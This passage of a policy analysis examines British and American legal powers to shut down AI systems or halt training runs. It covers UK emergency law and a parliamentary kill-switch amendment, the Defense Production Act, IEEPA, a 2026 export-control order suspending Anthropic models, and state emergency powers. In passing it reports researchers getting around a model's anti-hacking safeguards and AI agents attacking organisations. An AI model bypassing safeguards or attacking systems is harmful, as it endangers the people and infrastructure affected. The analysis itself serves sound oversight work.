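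In its 2026 consultation, the Cabinet Office asks three questions about Part 2: whether the conditions are still appropriate, how well the arrangements for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland work, and whether respondents have anything to add, in up to 250 words. None mentions AI, but the consultation cites the Covid inquiry's recommendation, so an answer about interim powers for an AI crisis would fit the third question.

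The Cabinet Office's question about whether the Act should cover more critical infrastructure companies may matter more. Utilities and transport operators already have duties under Part 1 to cooperate with the emergency services and share information with them. If Parliament gave data center operators the same duties, officials would at least have contacts inside those companies before an emergency. The government says it will respond within 12 weeks of the October 4 closing date, but changing the Act itself would require another Act of Parliament.

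### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's case

*Preparing for AI security incidents*, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in late September 2025, makes the most developed argument for new British powers. Its author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, warned that ministers' levers might not be "attached to anything". According to TIME, the report makes 34 proposals for the government's promised but repeatedly delayed AI bill.

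The report's central claim is that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Whittaker quotes this line in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon. The Centre also calls the voluntary promises that ministers now rely on "imperfect and fragile". It wants ministers to be able to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do, and restrict access to their models during a crisis. Under its proposals, companies would have to report serious incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises with the leading companies.

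The Centre presents these powers as an alternative to regulating the models themselves. Shaffer Shane told TIME that emergency preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want", and planning for the consequences. The proposals are therefore better suited to stopping deployment than stopping training, although a general power to direct companies might cover both.

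The central claim is too strong as a statement about the law. Section 22 would let ministers do all three things on the Centre's list during an emergency, at least to a company operating in Britain: demand information, give directions and ban access to a model. Shaffer Shane is right that "20- or 50 year-old legislation" was never meant for this technology, but that does not rule out using the 2004 Act, which Parliament wrote for emergencies it could not foresee.

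His proposals are much more convincing about what happens before an emergency. Without an emergency, ministers can't use Part 2 to make companies report incidents or to make a developer rehearse a shutdown. That is a reason to legislate even if the lawyers are right that the emergency power already exists.

### The 2026 amendments and the government's replies

The Centre focused on the AI bill, but the debate over shutdown powers took place over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly deals with the security of essential services. That bill had not passed when the parliamentary session ended in April 2026, and the government carried it over to the next one, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). In May it was at report stage, when the whole House of Commons can debate amendments, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office.

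Alex Sobel's amendment, NC12, attracted eleven co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with an independent. In the text published by Parliament, Sobel, in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers or AI systems. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

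- something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant network or information system
- the use or operation of an AI system had caused or contributed to this
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life

In some ways this is better than Part 2. It covers damage to national security without requiring war or terrorism, which fills a gap in the 2004 Act. It doesn't expire after 30 days. A data center would also have to complete an incident report and take steps to prevent a recurrence before reopening, whereas under Part 2 the operator could restart as soon as the regulations lapsed.

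In other ways it is narrower. The AI system must be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so a research prototype used only inside a company, like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack, might not count. The amendment also gave ministers no immediate power, because they would first have to make regulations under the new law. If ministers hadn't finished those regulations before a crisis, they would have to rely on Part 2.

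The amendment would let operators go to the High Court, which could also award compensation, and would require the minister to report each shutdown direction to Parliament within seven days. The text requires written notice of action that officials have already taken, so the notice Computer Weekly describes could arrive after the shutdown.

On June 3 the Commons still had not considered the amendment. The bill moved to the House of Lords, and by September Lord Clement-Jones was arguing there for a similar emergency power. ITPro reported the objection that a kill switch would solve only half the problem, because British companies would still rely on foreign technology. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, said it was better to direct regulated operators.

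Her answer has some merit. Regulated operators already deal with a regulator and know roughly what the law expects of them, which is the advantage the Cabinet Office sees in specific emergency laws. Its weakness is that it reaches only regulated operators, and Lord Birt complained that the bill covers only 12 infrastructure sectors, according to Mondaq. Ordering a hospital to disconnect its computers could protect the hospital, but the agents would keep running and could attack somebody else. Ordering a data center to switch off its machines would stop the agents there. The developer can stop the agents most precisely, but it may not be a regulated operator.

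By early October the government had tabled 64 amendments, some of them on high-risk technology suppliers. Lord Holmes, a critic of the bill, had proposed another 48. Lord Tarassenko wanted to give statutory powers to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, an idea the government resisted.

On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government was examining stronger legal protections and preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). "We will use every power at our disposal," he said, in a speech reported in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. That promise would include Part 2, but it is not a statement that Part 2 lets ministers shut down a model. A plain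 public statement of the government's legal view would help a company decide whether to obey an order, and ministers could make one with little difficulty.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, told IT Pro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned that a duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as operators of essential services. Companies reporting an attack would then usually not know whose agents had carried it out, as Hugging Face did not in July.

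The government tabled its own clause a week later. The inspection powers that Smith describes partly address Polo's point, because inspections could reach developers as well as victims. The details are still to come, and Telecompaper reports that the government plans secondary legislation and a consultation with industry.

In October 2026 the bill was still in the House of Lords, and the Commons will have to agree to anything peers add. If ministers needed to shut down an AI system in the meantime, they would probably have to make regulations under Part 2 of the 2004 Act.

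## Can the Defense Production Act be used to stop AI work?

The Defense Production Act might let the president halt a training run, but Congress wrote it to get goods made and delivered, not to stop work. British ministers could ban an activity in emergency regulations, whereas an American official using this Act would have to present the ban as a decision about how to distribute chips, computing services or data centers. Whether that would succeed depends mainly on how broadly a court would read the Act's word "allocate".

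### What the Act lets the president do

The Act originally had seven titles, or parts. Congress let four expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. One of the four let officials requisition property, so they could have halted a training run by taking over the machines. Three titles remain. Title I lets the president give orders to industry. Title III lets the government pay for more production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains the definitions, the power to demand information and a system for voluntary agreements among companies.

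Section 101, in Title I, provides for priority orders and allocation orders. If the Pentagon places a priority order for servers, the manufacturer normally has to accept it and build those servers before anyone else's. The allocation power is broader. The president can allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever way and on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense.

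Agencies routinely use priority orders, including for software, but they have used the allocation power far less. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the Korean War as the main example, when the government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. It cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that officials have barely used the power since.

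The president must make two extra findings before the government can use section 101 to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs for the material without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, describes these findings as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute requires them only for controlling a material's general distribution.

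This makes it easier to halt one training run than to halt deployment. An order about one cluster of linked chips doesn't control the general distribution of anything, but an order to withdraw a model from every customer in the country might, if a court treated the model as a "material". Officials would then have to find that the model they wanted to ban was scarce and essential to the national defense.

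The Act defines national defense broadly, but mostly as a list of programs and activities, such as energy production and stockpiling. Officials therefore need to name the program that an order supports, and "making AI safer" is not on the list. Protecting the power grid from a particular model would fit much better.

Title VII contains provisions that would matter in a halt. Section 705 lets the president demand information, records and testimony, and inspect premises, when he considers it necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. Section 706 lets the government ask a federal court to order a company to comply. A court order is a more serious threat to a large developer than the Act's $10,000 fine, because a judge can penalize a company that ignores it for contempt and increase the penalties every day.

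Section 707 protects companies that obey. If the government orders a cloud provider to cut off a developer and the developer sues for breach of contract, the provider doesn't have to pay damages, even if a court later rules that the order was invalid. The provider therefore has good reason to comply at once and little reason to challenge the order in court. The developer has much more reason to challenge it, because it stands to lose its training run. If officials expected resistance, they would do better to send the order to the cloud provider.

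### Why the Act mostly increases production

Governments usually invoke the Act to increase supply. During the pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used it to get more vaccines, tests and medical equipment. In April 2026, President Trump invoked Title III for a series of energy projects. In June he used the Act's system of voluntary agreements to address bottlenecks in munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

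Title III does not help officials who want a company to do less. Most of Title I does not help either, because a priority order requires a company to supply something. Such an order can stop other work only by taking up the capacity that work needs.

The government could try to use this side effect by placing a priority order for all the computing time on a developer's cluster, so that the training run would have to wait. But the government would have to pay for the time and should have a real defense use for it, which could plausibly be searching for the security flaws that the dangerous model might exploit. Renting thousands of chips and leaving them idle would look like a pretext. The developer could also move its run to another cluster, so officials might have to rent one cluster after another.

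### The argument from "allocate"

The argument for a halt starts from the ordinary meaning of "allocate." If the government can decide who receives a resource and on what conditions, it can decide that one use receives nothing. The Act's broad definitions support this argument. "Facilities" covers most kinds of buildings, including data centers, and "materials" covers components and finished products, including chips. "Services" is also broad and probably covers the cloud computing that developers rent.

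The Commerce Department's own regulations also support this reading. They provide for three types of allocation order:

- a set-aside, which makes a company reserve capacity for government orders
- an allotment, which caps how much of a resource can go to a particular use
- an allocation directive, which tells a company to take certain actions or refrain from them

Under the regulations, a directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or ban it from using selected materials, services or facilities. That is very close to a halt order, and it is evidence against the claim that the Act can only make companies produce things.

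Older precedents date from the Second World War. In 1942 the War Production Board, which ran American industry during the war, ordered gold mines it considered nonessential to close, hoping that the miners and equipment would move to metals the war effort needed. In *L.P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld an order that cut off a fuel oil dealer's supplies for about a year because the dealer had broken the rationing rules. The order was based on a wartime statute with almost the same wording on allocation as the Defense Production Act. The Court reasoned that the government could send scarce fuel to dealers who would distribute it properly.

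But the Court added that it would be a very different case if officials had cut off the dealer for reasons unrelated to distributing fuel efficiently. This is the main difficulty for an AI halt. The government wanted the gold miners and the fuel oil to be used elsewhere. In an AI halt, it would want the chips to stop running a particular program and would have no other use for them.

The text gives supporters of a halt a reasonable answer. The wartime statute allowed allocation only when defense needs would cause a shortage. Congress left that condition out of the general allocation power it passed in 1950 and mentioned scarcity only in the separate rule about the civilian market, which suggests that other allocation orders don't require a shortage.

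Judges could therefore uphold a halt based on the Act's wording, but they might well strike it down if they considered the Act's purpose. They could also strike it down under the major questions doctrine, which makes courts skeptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine against the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. Stopping one training run for a few weeks would be a much smaller claim of power than imposing a tariff on most imports, so officials would have good legal reasons to keep any order narrow.

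### Working through an order against one cluster

Suppose that a developer is training a model at a data center in Texas, and tests suggest that the model could break into the control systems of power companies. The White House wants to bar the developer from using that cluster for the run for 60 days. Officials would need to do the following:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines in writing that protecting the grid from this threat is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. An executive order from 2012, number 13603, requires a determination of this kind.
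2. The Commerce Department takes charge, because the same order makes it responsible for materials, services and facilities that no other department covers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs the regulations, known as the Defense Priorities and Allocations System.
3. Commerce writes a plan that explains what it is allocating, for what purpose and for how long, and how this will affect civilian customers.
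4. Commerce shows that the order fits its policy on when to allocate. The policy requires a shortage that priority orders can't fix, or can fix only by severely disrupting the normal economy.
5. If the order would control the general distribution of a material, Commerce makes the two scarcity findings and the president approves them. An order about one cluster probably doesn't need this step.
6. Commerce sends the company a signed directive that names the cluster and the banned run and gives start and end dates.

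President Trump changed the 2012 order in September 2026, but the reported change concerns energy. According to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), both departments can now use certain powers over energy independently.

The fourth step is the weakest. There is no chip shortage in this example, so Commerce could not honestly meet its own policy. It could amend the policy, because the shortage requirement comes from the regulations and not from the statute's general allocation power. The Act also lets agencies skip the usual public comment period in urgent cases. But if Commerce rewrote the rule on the day of a crisis to permit the order it was about to issue, the developer's lawyers could easily challenge the change. A change made before a crisis would be much easier to defend and would take the department little work.

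Amending the regulations wouldn't settle what "allocate" means in the statute, so the company could still argue that Commerce was banning an activity and calling the ban distribution. Officials could improve their chances of defeating that argument by sending the chips to a real competing use, such as defensive security work.

The order also names only one cluster, so the developer could copy its saved weights and continue the run somewhere else. A better directive would bar the developer from continuing that run on any cluster in the United States, and Commerce would send matching directives to the large cloud providers. Each addition would make the halt more effective but also make it look less like an allocation of particular facilities.

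### The Institute for Law & AI's reading

The July 2024 memorandum by Bullock and colleagues for the Institute for Law & AI is the fullest sympathetic account of how the government could use the Act to address AI. They think the text of Title I could support a wide range of measures because Congress has defined national defense broadly.

They focused mainly on a permanent system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the development and release of frontier models. They concluded that existing laws could not support a system that large and that Congress would probably have to pass a new law. They also thought a president should not normally create such a program alone. These doubts apply less to a single temporary order, which isn't a licensing system. But a government would be building one if it kept renewing its halts or required developers to ask permission before each large training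 run.

### The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is the clearest example of the Act being applied to AI developers. It used the Act's Title VII power to collect information and did not order anyone to stop work. Companies developing the largest models had to report their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

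The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters, which an official drafting the Texas order would need to know. President Trump revoked the reporting order, so the government no longer receives this information regularly, although it could use section 705 to ask for it again.

Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans called the reporting duty "overreach". Section 705 lets the president collect information to enforce or administer the Act. A critic could say that safety test results don't help him do either, because the Act contains no program for making AI models safe. This is a better legal objection than the one about a "national emergency".

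The government would probably reply that it can't allocate computing power without knowing who has it and what they are doing with it. This argument is fairly convincing for requiring companies to report where their clusters are. It is less convincing for red-team results, unless Title I also lets officials restrict a cluster because of what runs on it. The legal case for collecting safety information therefore depends partly on the legal case for halting AI work. President Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on either question.

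### The threat against Anthropic

The Trump administration later threatened to go much further than the reporting duty. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24, 2026, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said he would use the Act to make the company provide its technology unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

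Rozenshtein distinguishes between two demands the government might have made. It might have sought the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions, or a version retrained to remove Claude's built-in safeguards.

Rozenshtein considers the first demand a close call. The government could argue that it wants the same model on different terms, and that the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses allows this. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of its service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Commerce's regulations let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the memorandum, thought that neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government.

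Forced retraining would be much harder to defend. A retrained Claude looks like a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly let the government make a company create one. Baker argues that Congress should have said so plainly if it wanted this, although federal agencies have read the Act more broadly. The government could answer that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one of those requests. But the FBI relied on a much vaguer statute, so the Pentagon would have had a stronger case.

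The Pentagon then used a different power to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. No judge decided what the Defense Production Act would have allowed.

Hegseth wanted to force a company to supply something, whereas a halt would forbid it to use something, so a company fighting a halt would lose some of Anthropic's best arguments. A company told to stop a training run couldn't argue that the government was demanding a product it doesn't make. It would also be harder to argue that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects, which Rozenshtein identifies as an unsettled free speech argument against retraining. The company could still claim that training a model is a form of expression that a ban restricts, but an order based on a model's hacking ability has little to do with the model's opinions.

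The government would also lose its safest argument. In the Anthropic dispute, it could present its demand as the purchase of an existing service, which is what the Act is for. A halt would involve no purchase, so the government couldn't use the well-established priority power and would have to rely on the allocation power alone. The major questions doctrine could count against the government in either case.

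Rozenshtein also notes that Hegseth contradicted himself by calling Anthropic a supply chain risk while threatening to use the law on the premise that its technology was essential to national defense. Officials ordering a halt could get into similar trouble if they claimed that a cluster was urgently needed for defense when their real concern was the model running on it. They would be safer giving the real reason and defending the broad reading of "allocate" openly.

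Even an uncertain power can be a useful threat. Baker writes that potential authority can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. A developer with doubts about its training run might agree to pause rather than fight. Anthropic's resistance in February shows that such threats don't always work, at least when the company objects on principle and believes it may be legally in the right.

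### Is the Act still in force?

The Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended it, though only until December 11. The extension was part of H.R. 6500, a short-term spending law that the president signed on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The text in the Congressional Record (2026) changes only the Act's expiration date, so officials kept the same powers.

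Congress has recently renewed the Defense Production Act for short periods. The Act lapsed in October 2025. In November, Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and in December extended it again to September 30. The Act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included all the fighting in the Gulf War, so even a war doesn't guarantee that Congress will renew it on time.

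The next deadline comes at a time of political uncertainty. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short extension of expiring programs among the likely outcomes, but says a partial government shutdown is also possible. The December 2025 renewal was part of the annual defense bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says the annual bill's future was uncertain in November 2026, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

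H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031, and limit the allocation power in Title I. The president could use Title I only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

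That would remove one of the Act's main advantages for a halt, which is that officials don't have to show an emergency. The president could still declare a national emergency over a dangerous model, but he would have to do it publicly, and the company could challenge the link between the emergency and the order. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also limit control of a material's general distribution to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days, which is long enough for an emergency halt but not for a permanent ban.

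If Congress let the Act lapse, the president could not issue new priority or allocation orders or demand information under section 705. A halt already in force would be legally doubtful, since the company could argue that the order expired with the Act. A 60-day order signed in mid-November would run past the Act's December expiration date, so its drafters would have to plan for a possible lapse.

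A few of the Act's provisions have no expiry date, including the protection for companies that obey orders and the system of voluntary agreements. If the other powers lapsed, officials could still bring developers together to negotiate a joint pause. The developers would have some protection from antitrust law, which might otherwise treat an agreement among competitors to stop work as illegal. This could help if each company was willing to stop only if its rivals did too, but a company that wanted to continue training could refuse to sign.

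## Which other US powers could stop a company, and has any been used?

If Congress lets the Defense Production Act lapse, or judges read "allocate" narrowly, officials will need another law to stop a company. The president has emergency powers over transactions involving foreigners, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company exports technology, and governors can take over private property in a disaster. Commerce used its export powers in June 2026, and that same day Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide.

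### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

IEEPA is mainly a sanctions law, which presidents use to freeze bank accounts, ban imports and forbid Americans to trade with particular people or countries. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can regulate, block or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Anyone who deliberately breaks such an order risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than under the Defense Production Act.

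The president could use this power to bar an American developer from selling model access to customers in a hostile country, or a cloud provider from renting chips to a foreign group training a dangerous model. He can also freeze property while officials investigate, which would help if the evidence was still incomplete.

The hardest case is a purely domestic training run, such as an American company training an unreleased model on its own chips in Texas. The law requires both a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property or transaction that the president wants to block, and this run seems to have neither. No foreign customer has a right to use the model yet, and a Canadian engineer who works on it has no property interest in the weights.

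Government lawyers could try to find a foreign interest in the company's ownership, such as the Japanese firm SoftBank's large stake in OpenAI. Shareholders don't normally own a company's machines or files, but judges have read "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity. The charity was an American corporation with legal title to the money, but the court thought it was enough that foreigners were meant to benefit from it.

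That argument might satisfy the property requirement, but not the requirement of a foreign threat. A danger that began in Texas isn't a foreign threat just because the company has a foreign shareholder. The president would have a much better case if a foreign company had rented the Texas chips.

IEEPA also has an exemption for "informational materials". The president can't use the law to ban, directly or indirectly, the import or export of information in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

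An AI developer could make a similar argument if the president banned foreigners from using its chatbot, because the chatbot's answers are text, pictures and code. The government could reply that a model that breaks into computer networks is a working tool, not a publication. It could also try to avoid the exemption, which doesn't protect some materials already under export controls for national security reasons. Judges have not decided how any of this applies to model weights.

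### What the tariff ruling changed

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 on February 20, 2026, that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports. The majority reasoned that regulating is different from taxing, and that Congress explicitly says so when it delegates the power to tax.

The ruling does little to limit a president who wants to stop a transaction. A halt raises no revenue, and the statute contains the words "block" and "prohibit", so officials wouldn't need to read "regulate" broadly to justify one. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of the president's power over imports.

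The Court's majority described IEEPA's powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company training a model on its own machines in Texas could argue that it is neither kind of actor. The description doesn't settle the point, because the Court was explaining why the law doesn't cover taxes, but it fits the law's foreign-interest requirement well.

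The ruling is also weaker authority on the major questions doctrine than it first appears. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine to reject the tariffs. Three other justices in the majority thought ordinary reading of the statute was enough, so the passage on the doctrine is not binding precedent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. But Roberts wrote that emergency statutes get no exception from the doctrine, and a majority had already rejected a similar argument in 2023, when the Court struck down President Biden's student loan plan. A president who claimed a very large power over AI therefore could not count on avoiding the doctrine by invoking an emergency.

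The slow pace of the tariff case favors the government. President Trump announced the first of these tariffs on February 1, 2025. Lower courts ruled against them but put their own decisions on hold, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled more than a year later. If judges treated an AI halt the same way, the crisis could be over before the Supreme Court decided whether the order was lawful.

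### How Commerce stopped Fable 5

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to send certain goods, software or technology abroad, and the president doesn't have to declare an emergency first. These export controls can also apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export").

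Commerce can act without publishing a rule by sending an individual company an "is-informed letter", which tells the company that it now needs a license for a particular activity. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and keeps them private.

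Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

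On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

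Anthropic cut off Americans as well, although the letter did not order it to. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. A developer that already checked its customers' passports could have obeyed the same letter and continued to serve Americans, so the worldwide shutdown resulted partly from how Anthropic ran its service.

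Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 it let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it removed the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The suspension lasted about 18 days.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government early access to future models. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Although the export law doesn't set up a system for approving AI models, Commerce ran one for Anthropic alone for two weeks.

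### Was the order lawful?

Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second was a regulation meant to keep exports away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

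Mayer Brown found problems with both. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive a copy of it, and Commerce had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought Commerce lacked that power.

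These objections are serious, and the last looks the strongest. The Fable 5 letter depended on treating ordinary online use as an export, so if a court rejected that view, little of the order would remain.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the license requirement a week later, which left the company with much less to sue over.

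Export controls are also harder for companies to challenge because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce went beyond its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't make the usual claim that officials weighed the evidence badly.

Anthropic could have disputed the evidence. The government had described the problem only verbally, and the letter gave no details. Anthropic later tested the method in the Amazon report on older and weaker models. It reported that several of them found the same security flaws and that all of them could write the one piece of attack code Fable 5 had produced. Anthropic had a commercial interest in these findings, but they are specific enough for others to check.

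Some observers also suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Just Security noted that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing the reasons for its order. Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute.

OpenAI also delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to, and first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners. It had a good reason to agree, because a competitor had just lost its best products for two weeks.

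### Why the same letter would not stop training

The Fable 5 case is the best evidence that the US government can stop a model's release without emergency law. It is also evidence against the claim that existing powers are too slow, at least when the company cooperates. Officials did not need to show that the model had harmed anyone, so the halt was precautionary.

But the letter did not stop Anthropic from training another model, or from letting its American staff use this one, which was already finished. A company that trains a model in Texas with American engineers doesn't export anything, so it wouldn't need an export license, however dangerous the model.

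Commerce could make such a training run slower and more difficult. If it put export controls on the unfinished model as technology, the developer would have to remove foreign nationals from the project, which could cause long delays at a company that recruits worldwide. Commerce can also block exports of American chips to a data center abroad. However, a developer with enough American engineers and enough chips in the US could continue.

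The case is also a poor guide to what would happen if a company refused to comply. Anthropic complied within hours while insisting that the government was wrong. If it had refused, Commerce could have sought fines and prosecutions under the 2018 Act, but it would have needed another power to enter a data center and switch off the machines. The order would also have been useless if Anthropic had published the weights.

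### What a governor could do

Governors have wide powers inside their own states, and they don't need a foreign link. Once the governor of California has proclaimed a state of emergency, the Emergency Services Act gives him several powers that could apply to AI:

- He can exercise all the state's police power in the affected area, meaning its general authority to protect people's health and safety.
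- He can issue orders that have the force of law.
- He can "commandeer or utilize" private property and personnel if he thinks it necessary, but the state must pay reasonable value.
- He can suspend state agencies' rules, and statutes that set procedures for state business, if they would get in the way of the response.

Suspending rules would be the least useful of these powers. It would let state officials hire experts or sign contracts faster, but it wouldn't stop a training run, because developers don't need a state permit for each one.

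Commandeering property would work better. State officials could take over a data center hall and switch off what was running in it. The state could owe an enormous amount, since a large cluster contains billions of dollars' worth of chips, although it would presumably pay only for the time it kept them. The power over personnel is unusual and possibly more helpful, because the governor could try to make a company's engineers carry out the shutdown.

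The cheapest option would be to order that nobody may run a particular model in California. During the pandemic, Governor Gavin Newsom closed businesses and told people to stay at home by executive order. In 2021 a state appeals court held that the California Emergency Services Act lets governors make orders of this kind, which change the law for everyone rather than just directing state agencies. That precedent would help support an AI halt if the governor could first show that there is an emergency.

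Breaking an emergency order is only a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in jail, or both. A governor facing a defiant company would do better to ask a judge for an injunction or take control of the building.

An order from California's governor is also most useful for reaching a company's staff. OpenAI and Anthropic may run their models in other states, but many of the staff who control those models work in San Francisco. The governor could order them to act even if the chips were in Texas, though the companies might argue that California was regulating business in another state.

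### The limits that states added after Covid-19

Many state legislatures thought that governors had held too much power for too long during the pandemic, so they shortened how long emergency powers last. Under a 2021 Kentucky law, emergency orders that restrict private businesses expire after 30 days unless the legislature extends them. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution the same year, and disaster declarations there now end after 21 days unless the legislature approves an extension.

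California sets no fixed limit on how long an emergency can last. The governor must end it as soon as conditions allow, and the legislature can end it by a vote of both houses. The state's Covid emergency lasted almost three years. A halt in California could therefore continue through a long investigation, while a governor in Pennsylvania would need the legislature's approval to continue one past three weeks.

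As in Britain, a limit of a few weeks would be a bigger problem for halting training than for stopping a model that is already attacking hospitals.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues for a larger role for state legislatures. There is a good case for this before an emergency, when legislators can decide what evidence a governor needs, how long a halt may last and who pays for it. A company would then find it harder to claim that the governor had invented the power. Legislatures would be much less useful during an emergency. The Texas legislature, for example, meets in regular session for only 140 days every two years, and only the governor can call it back in between. It would be sensible for legislators to write the rules early, let the governor act first, and vote soon afterward on whether the halt should continue.

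In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott also paused grid approvals for new data centers but left running sites alone. The pause could reduce the compute available for future models, but it could not stop a model already in training, because its developer would already have a working site. Refusing a new connection is also a much easier decision for a governor than closing a data center that customers depend on.

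### What the new bills would add

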